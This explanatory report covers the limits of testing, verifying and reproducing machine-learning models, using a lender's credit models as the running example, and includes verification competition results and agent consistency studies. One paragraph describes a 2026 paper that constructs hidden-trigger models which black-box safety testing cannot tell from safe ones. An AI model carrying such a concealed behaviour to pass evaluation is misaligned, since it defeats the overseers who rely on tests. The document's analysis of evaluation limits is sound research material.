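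Scarce data still limits what a test can establish unless the tester can search most of the possible values. A form with only three boxes, for incomes up to $300,000, debts up to $100,000 and loans up to $50,000, all in whole dollars, allows 1.5 quadrillion combinations. Luo and Barber conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability for every possible procedure.

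Simple models are almost as hard to certify as complex ones. Kim and Barber found that the limit hardly changes when the tester can read every trained model in full, or even knows that they are all linear formulas. A lender can understand every weight in this month's scorecard without knowing how the procedure that chose those weights would react to different data.

### Ways around the theorem

The main objection to this result is that it requires a test to be valid for every possible procedure, including ones nobody would build, such as one that goes wrong at $7,312.48. A lender that knows how its procedure works can use that knowledge to assess stability. For example, a nearest-neighbour method predicts from the most similar past cases, so removing one record affects only the predictions for similar applicants. Mathematicians have also proved stability for ridge regression, a common way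 of fitting linear formulas. A lender can also train many models on random subsets of the data and average them, which makes most procedures more stable but can use the data less efficiently.

Finding instability is also much easier than ruling it out. If a procedure meets the 10% limit, a fresh comparison will show a large change at most one time in ten, so a lender that sees a large change in both of its first two independent comparisons has strong evidence of a problem.

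How feasible testing is also depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how a method behaves on training sets of 1,000 records may have enough data for hundreds of such sets. For a model that only predicts "repays" or "defaults", applications with no known outcome also count towards κ, and lenders usually have plenty of those. Kim and Barber also suggest a weaker property that may be easier to test, which is whether the procedure is stable on the particular data set the lender already has, but they leave this as an open question.

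In other respects, the lender's problem is harder than the one in the theorem. Its monthly retraining may replace thousands of records at once. A single comparison of models trained on two non-overlapping samples of 40,000 records requires 80,000 records. In practice, people who measure retraining variation reuse overlapping data, which gives useful estimates but not a guarantee that holds without assumptions.

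### The accuracy of a training procedure

Even accuracy is hard to test when the claim is about a training procedure rather than one finished model. A vendor might tell the lender that its software "produces accurate models from 40,000 loans". Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish this claim from the claim that a particular model is accurate, which a held-out set can settle.

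In one of their examples, half of all cases are "yes" and half are "no", and the tester only wants to show that the procedure beats a coin flip on average. The tester has one more record than a training set requires. Even if the procedure always produces a perfect model, no black-box test that is valid for all procedures can have power much above 2α. With α at 5%, a perfect procedure would pass at most about one time in ten. Cross-validation, in which the tester repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, is a black-box test, so it has the same limit.

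Assuming the procedure is stable doesn't help much either. Luo and Barber found that the limit stays the same unless the procedure is so stable that all its models have nearly the same accuracy, in which case testing one of them is enough. When errors can be arbitrarily large, as with uncapped financial losses, no valid test can beat random guessing.

The lender's February test result therefore doesn't guarantee that the model it trains in March will be accurate. The lender can check each new model on held-out cases before using it, though this is tedious. Testing one model can't establish retraining stability, however, because that property concerns differences between models.

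### Robustness depends on the worst case

Some robustness results are averages too. The lender can add random typing errors to 1,000 files, measure the model's accuracy on them and use Hoeffding's bound to calculate a margin of error. But it may want to make a stronger claim that a single exception would disprove, for instance that no typing error of a certain kind can turn an approval into a refusal.

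AESIA's example, in which a tester changes 5% of the words in a complaint, shows how many exceptions there could be. In a 100-word complaint, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five words. If each word has ten possible substitutes, there are 100,000 ways to replace any given five, so one complaint has about 7.5 trillion variants. A computer that tested 1,000 variants a second would need almost 240 years to test them all.

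Suppose the tester tries 10,000 random variants and the system handles all of them correctly. This shows, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about 0.03% of the 7.5 trillion variants, so it could still fail on 2 billion of them. That may be acceptable for accidental changes, but not for deliberate ones.

The tester could narrow the claim to changes of only two words. That gives 495,000 variants, which the same computer could check in about eight minutes. Changing three words gives 162 million, which would take almost two days. A tester can therefore establish complete robustness to very small changes by trying them all, but each extra word at first makes the task hundreds of times larger.

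A directed search, in which the tester uses earlier answers to choose the next variant, often finds failures that random sampling misses. One failure disproves the claim, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives lower bounds on the errors of such testing when a model behaves differently in some rare, hidden situation. The problem arises when the number of tests multiplied by the chance of meeting the situation in each test is roughly one or less, and choosing the tests adaptively doesn't remove it. The paper also uses cryptographic functions to construct unsafe models that a tester with realistic computing power can't tell from safe ones without a secret key.

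Those constructions are deliberate, and most models contain nothing like them. But to draw conclusions about untested variants, the tester has to assume that similar inputs get similar outputs, which is what the test was supposed to show.

Sampling looks even weaker for numerical inputs, because an income can in principle take infinitely many values. Kim and Barber's framework for black-box tests rules out calculating a maximum over all inputs for this reason. But a tester who can inspect the model may not need to sample. Suppose a scorecard adds one point for every $1,000 of income and subtracts two for every $1,000 of debt. If each figure is wrong by at most $500, the score can change by at most 1.5 points, so any applicant more than 1.5 points above the cut-off will stay above it despite such errors. This calculation is much harder for neural networks, although formal verification can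 sometimes cover every variant within set limits.

### Models that agree on every test case

A test set from the training population can't show which of two models is right about cases outside it. Suppose the lender collected all its records while the central bank's interest rate was exactly 2%, and it has two formulas for the loss on a default:

- Model A: 0.1 × debt
- Model B: 0.1 × debt + $1,000 × (interest rate − 2)

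At a rate of 2%, the second term in model B is zero, so the two models give the same answer for every loan in the records. Ten million more test cases from the same period wouldn't distinguish them. If the rate rises to 5%, model B predicts $3,000 more on each loan than model A. Either could be correct, because the records contain no information about what happens at 5%.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves a general version of this that also covers inputs that vary only a little in the test data. If the rate had moved between 1.9% and 2.1%, the two models would have differed by at most $100, which ordinary variation in losses could easily hide.

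The paper concludes that a buyer who can only send inputs to a vendor's model can't rule out this kind of failure before using the model. The buyer would need access to the model's internals, perhaps through an audit at the vendor's offices. The lender could learn from such an audit that model B depends on the interest rate, but not whether a loss model should. The theorem doesn't cover monitoring the model in use, because by then the new inputs are visible.

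D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this situation is common in practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Which of these models the pipeline returns depends on factors unrelated to the task, such as the random numbers used to start training.

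They distinguish this from cases in which the data favour the wrong behaviour. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink does help to predict the diagnosis in those images, so relying on it would also improve the model's score on held-out images with the same marks, and better random choices wouldn't fix the model.

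### Lending in a second country

Suppose the lender wants to expand into a neighbouring country. It has applications from there but no repayment records, so it has to rely on its loans at home. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions that might justify this:

- Applicants with identical files are equally likely to repay in both countries. Researchers call this covariate shift, because only the mix of applicants changes.
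- The applicants in the two countries look alike, according to a distance suited to the type of model.
- Some single model of that type would make few mistakes in both countries.

Similar applicants and a good shared model are together enough, even without covariate shift. Covariate shift with only one of them is provably not enough.

Their example against covariate shift is artificial. In the lender's terms, every borrower at home has an income that is an odd number of dollars and repays, while every applicant abroad has an even-numbered income and defaults. No income occurs in both countries, so "identical files, identical chances" is automatically true. The populations also look almost the same, since any income bracket contains nearly the same share of each. But a simple model trained at home would be wrong about nearly everyone abroad.

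Neither a better learning method nor more data of the same kind would help. Suppose all the applicants abroad repay in one world and all default in another. The lender has the same loans at home and the same applications from abroad in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction for an applicant abroad is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. The lender's error rates for these applicants therefore add up to 100% across the two worlds, and at least one of them must be 50% or more.

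The positive result, from earlier work by Ben-David and others, is a bound on how far the error can rise:

error abroad ≤ error at home + distance + λ

The distance measures how different the applicants in the two countries look, and λ is the lowest sum of the two countries' error rates that any single model of that type could have. Suppose the lender's model has a 10% error at home, the distance is 0.05, and the best shared model would be wrong 10% of the time in each country, so λ is 0.20. The error abroad is then guaranteed to be at most 35%, though a bank might not find that guarantee very useful.

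The lender can estimate the distance from applications alone. It can't calculate λ without knowing who repays abroad, so it has to assume that λ is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later bounds that use other distances and can be tighter. The later bound most similar to this one still contains a term like λ that depends on outcomes in the new population.

A common remedy is to give more weight to past borrowers who resemble the new applicants. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can make a model much worse. They construct two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled new cases, so the lender couldn't tell from its data which task it had. Reweighting turns a model that is wrong about every new case into one that is almost always right in the first task, and does the reverse in the second.

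### Assumptions that do help

The most reliable solution is to get some labelled cases from the new population, because the impossibility results apply only without them. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to combine old and new labelled data, depending on how much there is of each and how much the populations differ. With 1,000 randomly chosen loans abroad whose outcomes are known, Hoeffding's bound applies again and gives a margin of 4.3 points. But the lender may have to wait years for those outcomes, and it would have to lend to some people its model would reject.

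Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, agree that adaptation is impossible without assumptions, but say that strict conditions such as covariate shift or label shift allow principled methods. Label shift means that the share of defaulters changes while defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of defaulters and 5% of repayers. With a default rate of 10%, it flags 12.5% of all applicants. If it starts to flag 20% of applicants and label shift holds, the lender can infer that the default rate has risen to 20% before any new loan defaults.

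Wu and colleagues list covariate shift even though Ben-David and colleagues found it insufficient. The difference is largely about how much past borrowers overlap with new applicants. Knowing that identical files have identical chances is useful when the lender has enough past borrowers like each new applicant, and useless when it has none. Even with enough overlap, the amount of data needed can be a problem. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that under covariate shift and other very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they studied, however, most of those cases can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

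Pretraining on other data doesn't remove the need for assumptions. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) considers models that first learn a general way of describing their inputs, as many pretrained models do. If such a description helps on one new population, there are infinitely many others on which it does worse than ignoring the input. Most of those populations may never occur, but ruling them out requires knowledge of the new population.

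Models can still work on new populations. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation works in practice, and they attribute its success to some similarity between the old and new data. They want researchers to state that similarity in terms that an expert in the field could judge. An experienced credit officer may well have a view on whether defaulters in a recession resemble defaulters in good years, but would find it much harder to judge whether λ is below 0.05.

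## Proving that a model is robust within set limits

Sampling alone can't prove that a model withstands every small change to an input, but a tester who has the model's weights can sometimes calculate the answer. This is called formal verification, and the property that testers most often try to prove is local robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for an input x₀ that the model classifies correctly:

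‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x₀)

Every input x within a distance ε of x₀ must get the same class as x₀. The tester chooses ε and how to measure distance. Most often, each number in the input may change by up to ε, and all of them may change at once.

### Bounds for one neuron

A simple example is a loan model with a single neuron. Its inputs are income (x₁) and debt (x₂), both in units of $100,000. It calculates h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and approves the loan if the score, h − 1, is above zero. An applicant who earns $100,000 and owes $50,000 has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, so h is 1.5 and the score is 0.5.

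Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest values that each step of the calculation can take. Suppose each figure may be wrong by up to 0.1, or $10,000. The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ combines the lowest income with the highest debt, which gives 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. The highest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and the score must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. These two short calculations show that the model approves every possible file in that range.

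If the figures may be wrong by up to 0.3, the lowest score is 1.4 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.4. An applicant with an income of $70,000 and debts of $80,000 gets exactly this score and is therefore a real counterexample. The counterexample isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because someone who earns $30,000 less and owes $30,000 more may deserve a different decision.

### Why the bounds loosen

In a larger network, intervals may give a lowest score that no input produces. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer calculate y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, intervals give a range of −4 to 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The interval range is too wide because the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although increasing x₂ raises y₁ and lowers y₂ by the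 same amount.

These overestimates compound from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some steps of a tighter method with plain intervals. This moved the final bounds by less than 6 in networks with four layers, but by up to 792 in one with six layers. Loose bounds leave more cases undecided, but they don't lead to false proofs.

The tighter method, CROWN, keeps each bound as a linear formula in the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out in the example above. The bounds still have some slack because max(0, x) bends at zero, and CROWN has to enclose it between straight lines whenever x could be either positive or negative.

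### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound removes slack by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose a model has one input x between −1 and 1, and its score is

1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The interval method lets each maximum take any value from 0 to 1, so its lower bound on the score is −0.5, which leaves the class undecided. But the two maximums can't both be positive. The second is zero when x is at least zero, and the first is zero when x is negative. In both cases the score is at least 0.5, which proves that the class never changes. If either case had stayed undecided, the tool would have split it again.

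With enough memory, a tool like this can eventually settle any case, apart from rounding errors, but it may need a lot of time. Each neuron that could fall on either side of its bend can double the number of combinations to check, so 50 such neurons allow about 1.1 quadrillion. Good tools rule out most of these early, but the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, which means no known method is fast on all of them.

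Memory is also a limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, before the tool stores any bounds. They divided the weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids these calculations and only requires the tester to run the model, but it replaces the model with a modified one. The smoothed model makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed model's class can't change within a distance

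R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B is the probability that it assigns one to the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

This is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the lender measures income and debt in thousands of dollars, the certificate covers a $1,000 error in income combined with a $500 error in debt (a distance of 1.12), but not $1,000 errors in both (1.41).

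The method works because similar files produce largely the same mix of noisy copies, so the share of copies in each class can only change gradually as the file changes. Sampling can therefore support a claim about untested inputs, which it can't do for an arbitrary model.

The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because testers usually cannot calculate p_A exactly for a large network. They estimate it from a limited number of runs and use a cautious lower bound. If 688 noisy copies all come back as "approve", p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.16. There is still up to a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong, so a lender that certified 10,000 applicants this way could expect up to ten false certificates. Even if 100,000 copies all came back as "approve", the radius would rise only to 1.91.

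The lender would also have to use the smoothed model for its real decisions, which would take many runs for each applicant. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the detail the model needs to be accurate.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

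The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Time limit per case | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 100% |
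| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

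The overall figure makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because nearly a third of the cases come from the tiny sentence classifiers. Without those cases, the winner settled 90.9%. But the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out cases that a quick method could already prove, so those results understate what the tools can do on ordinary inputs.

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The tool settled every case on a network with 138 million parameters, where some of the properties allowed only a single pixel to change, but it struggled with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply values that all depend on the input, and the products are hard to bound.

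Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 cases without a wrong answer. A team at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so building a competitive verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming.

Robustness is easier to prove for networks trained for this purpose, but the training can reduce accuracy. One such network correctly classified 83.5% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2 steps in each colour value, on a 255-step scale, would alter the answer. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share may be higher. A network of the same design trained to withstand 8 steps was correct on only 57.2% of images and provably robust on 35.5%.

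### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, while Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

Some errors by verification tools are hard to detect. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would look almost perfect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. On another benchmark, ACT lost points on seven of the eight cases that had counterexamples, which is a good reason to doubt its perfect score on transformers.

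Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is for tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. This would help regulators, who could then check a company's proof without trusting the company's verifier.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It doesn't set a value of ε or the share of cases that a system must pass, so two companies could follow it and prove very different levels of robustness.

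AESIA, whose guide refers providers to this series of standards, describes several properties other than the predicted class staying the same. One is a limit on how far a numerical output may move. In its example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, the dose has to stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Interval bounds suit this well because they directly give the highest dose the network could output for a range of sensor readings. Another property is reachability, which is whether a system that acts over several steps can end up in a particular state, such as a failure.

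### What a proof covers

A local proof covers one applicant and those with nearly identical files. Suppose the lender picks 1,000 files at random and its tool proves robustness for 800 of them. Hoeffding's bound then implies, with 95% confidence, that the tool could prove robustness for between 75.7% and 84.3% of all applicants. Many local proofs can support a statistical claim like this one, but they do not prove that the model is robust for every applicant.

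The proof also covers only the kind of change that the tester specified. An image classifier may provably withstand small changes in the brightness of every pixel and still fail when someone rotates the photograph. Testers can specify more realistic changes, but often only very small ones. In one competition benchmark, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. The winner settled 99 of the 100 cases, 93 of them with proofs, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the shaking of a real robot's camera.

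For text, even describing the change is difficult. In safeNLP, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained them all. The tools then had to prove that a small classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

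Each proof also applies to only one set of weights, so a lender that retrains its model every month has to redo its proofs each time. The mathematics differs slightly from the software, because many tools treat the model's arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers. A case very close to the boundary can therefore come out differently on another machine.

A failed attempt at a proof is often useful because it can produce a counterexample, which gives the developer a specific failure to examine. More than a third of the cases that the winning tool settled ended this way. On a traffic-sign benchmark, where one of the three networks was 96% accurate on German signs, the tool found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases and proved none, though the cases involved only three images per network.

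### Small control networks

Verification works best when a network has few inputs and its designers can write down what it should do. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. *MLEAP*, a 2024 report for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes the aim as a network that completely fits a set of lookup tables, so the correct advice is already known for every entry. Designers of systems that assess loans or diagnose patients rarely have such a complete set of correct answers.

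The competition version has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five possible outputs. The properties cover whole regions of flight conditions, not just the surroundings of single examples. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN took only about two seconds on many of them.

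Another benchmark uses control tasks with two to six inputs to test whether a controller meets a safety condition across the entire range of states. The winner proved that the condition held in six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. An aviation regulator could use a result like this directly if the range of states matches the system's operational design domain.

### Monotonicity in credit models

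A lender may want to guarantee that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. This property is called monotonicity. In the one-neuron loan model, income has a positive weight and the score never falls when h rises, so the property holds for every possible applicant and there is no need to choose ε. For an ordinary scorecard, the lender only has to check the signs of the weights. Developers can also build monotonicity into neural networks and tree ensembles by restricting their weights or splits during training.

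The restriction matters because accurate networks aren't necessarily monotonic. In a new competition benchmark that tests the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 cases.

Credit suits such a proof because the rule is easy to state and an applicant can understand it. But the other inputs don't always stay the same when income changes. If the model also uses the ratio of debt to income, a higher income changes both inputs, so the proof has to let both vary. Monotonicity guarantees only the direction in which the score can move, so a typing error can still change a decision.

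### How far proofs reach for language models

Robustness proofs are still far from covering the language models that companies use. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They tested whether its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would stay the same under small changes to the input. They could certify this for 20 of 50 inputs when they compared the token with all 50,257 in the vocabulary, and for 45 when they compared it with only the 20 most likely candidates.

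Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues changed those numbers by only 3–7% of the amount needed to reach the nearest other token. The certificates therefore don't cover replacing even one word. They also aren't strict proofs, because they rely on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. A strict bound exists, but it is so loose that it would certify much less. Searches for counterexamples to the certificates found none.

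Other groups are working on larger GPT models, but their work is far from covering the lender's payslip-reading agent, which writes hundreds of tokens and uses several tools, with each output affecting the next step.

A more practical option is to keep the language model out of the final decision. The agent could copy income and debts from the documents into a form, and a small scorecard with proven properties could then approve or refuse the loan. The proof would cover the decision for any figures on the form, but testing would still be needed to check whether the agent copies the right figures.

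## Experiments that repeat or retrain

Even if testers can't prove anything about a language-model agent, they can run it several times on the same task and compare the results. If a model is trained on a company's own records, they can retrain it on a different sample and see which people's predictions change. Both kinds of experiment have revealed variation that accuracy figures don't show.

### Five runs of every task

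Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require skills such as web browsing, reading files and writing code, and have short answers that a program can check. The second was 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. The researchers left out the other 24 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

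Each model attempted every task five times. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer this setting, so those models ran with their defaults.

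The outcome consistency score measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time:

C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent solves it in every run or in none, and 0 if the agent solves it in exactly half.

Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so every task contributes 1 and the agent's score is 1. The second solves each task in four out of five runs, so every task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² and the agent's score is 0.36.

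More intuitively, the score equals one minus twice the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. For the second agent, that chance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.32, or 0.36.

Five runs make an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task will, by luck, solve about a third of them in all five runs, and its consistency score will average 0.49. With 20 runs, the average would fall to 0.39. An agent that never solved anything would also score 1, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy.

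### Small gains in 24 months

Outcome consistency was modest for every model, as agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The newest models did not reliably improve on this across both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, such as searches and file edits, but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which would make it hard for a lender to budget for an agent.

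Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. This is possibly because the agent has a fixed set of tools in a closed environment on τ-bench, while on GAIA it works on the open web, where it can go wrong in more ways.

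Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. A lender that wanted to send doubtful files to a person would need an agent that can identify them. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every file could be right about 80% of the time, but its confidence scores wouldn't help staff choose which files to check.

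Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem, so they vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that a weak model fails many hard tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent. The researchers give this explanation for some models that scored higher for consistency on GAIA's harder questions.

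These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold could change the results. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models on τ-bench could easily be due to chance. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, Hoeffding's bound, which is conservative, gives an average consistency score a margin of error of up to 0.27 on τ-bench, compared with 0.11 on the 165 GAIA tasks.

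Rabanser and colleagues point out that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use, since the most accurate settings may involve some randomness. But some of the variation comes from outside the model, because web pages can change between runs and the simulated customer may word things differently. They also corrected an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the preprint's figures may differ from those in the final paper.

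### Whether accuracy will solve the problem

As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as in the example above, so this work is still needed. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make it unnecessary, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

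The formula shows how much accuracy can guarantee. If an agent's accuracy is a, the chance that two runs on a random file end differently is at most 2a(1 − a):

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency score | Most files, out of 10,000, on which two runs could differ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 3,200 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 198 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 20 |

The objection is therefore fairly strong for narrow tasks, such as copying an income from a typed payslip, where an agent might reach 99.9% accuracy, but much weaker for tasks that agents get right 80% or 90% of the time.

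Consistency also isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that requirements should depend on the use and become stricter as an agent acts more independently. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant to a loan officer who checks its work, but not an acceptable replacement for the officer. Pan and colleagues would count it as a reliability failure if a system expressed certainty while contradicting itself across repeated runs, and as a success if it detected that its reasoning was incomplete and passed the case to a person.

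### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even a model that always takes the most likely token often writes different text when given the same prompt again, because computers round numbers, and with rounding, the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

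Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers that their order still slightly affects the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that the order in which a graphics processor's cores finish their work, which many people had blamed, is not the main reason language models give different outputs for the same input. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result each time, and the calculations a language model uses to produce text normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

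The main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. To run quickly, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the order of addition, which can affect the rounding and, occasionally, the answer. A lender that submits the same file twice can't control how many other customers are using the server each time, though the content of their requests has no effect.

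The lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version, which the lab had not put much work into speeding up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes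 an extension of this method in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

The Feynman test used one prompt and one model, and most of the differences between the answers may have been harmless. Other experiments show that rounding can affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of batch size, number of processors and processor type. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write long texts where an early difference can grow.

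### Replaying a decision on another machine

A bank may have to reproduce a decision for an auditor months later, perhaps on newer hardware. Batch-invariant computation doesn't guarantee the same result, because another type of graphics processor can add numbers in a different order or round them differently.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared two solutions on three types of Nvidia processor. The older one, LayerCast, calculates with more digits, so differences rarely become large enough to change a token. In seven test calculations, it never gave exactly the same numbers on all three processors. The new one, ReproFuse, fixes the order of every addition and gave identical numbers in all seven. It also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, it covers only the linear layers, which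 do most of a model's arithmetic, so the remaining calculations could still differ.

Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler source of variation, the current date, which one of their models automatically received with each request. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts differ between processors that otherwise agreed. A tester could easily have blamed the hardware. The lender's agent might have the same problem if its instructions include the date, because the same file would then be a different input on Monday than on Tuesday.

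Making a decision reproducible doesn't make it better founded. If approval and refusal are almost equally likely for an applicant, batch-invariant computation produces the same answer every time. That is useful for an audit, but rerunning the file would no longer show how close the decision was. To find out, the lender could record the probabilities of the two answers, if the vendor makes them available, or make small changes to the file and see whether the answer changes.

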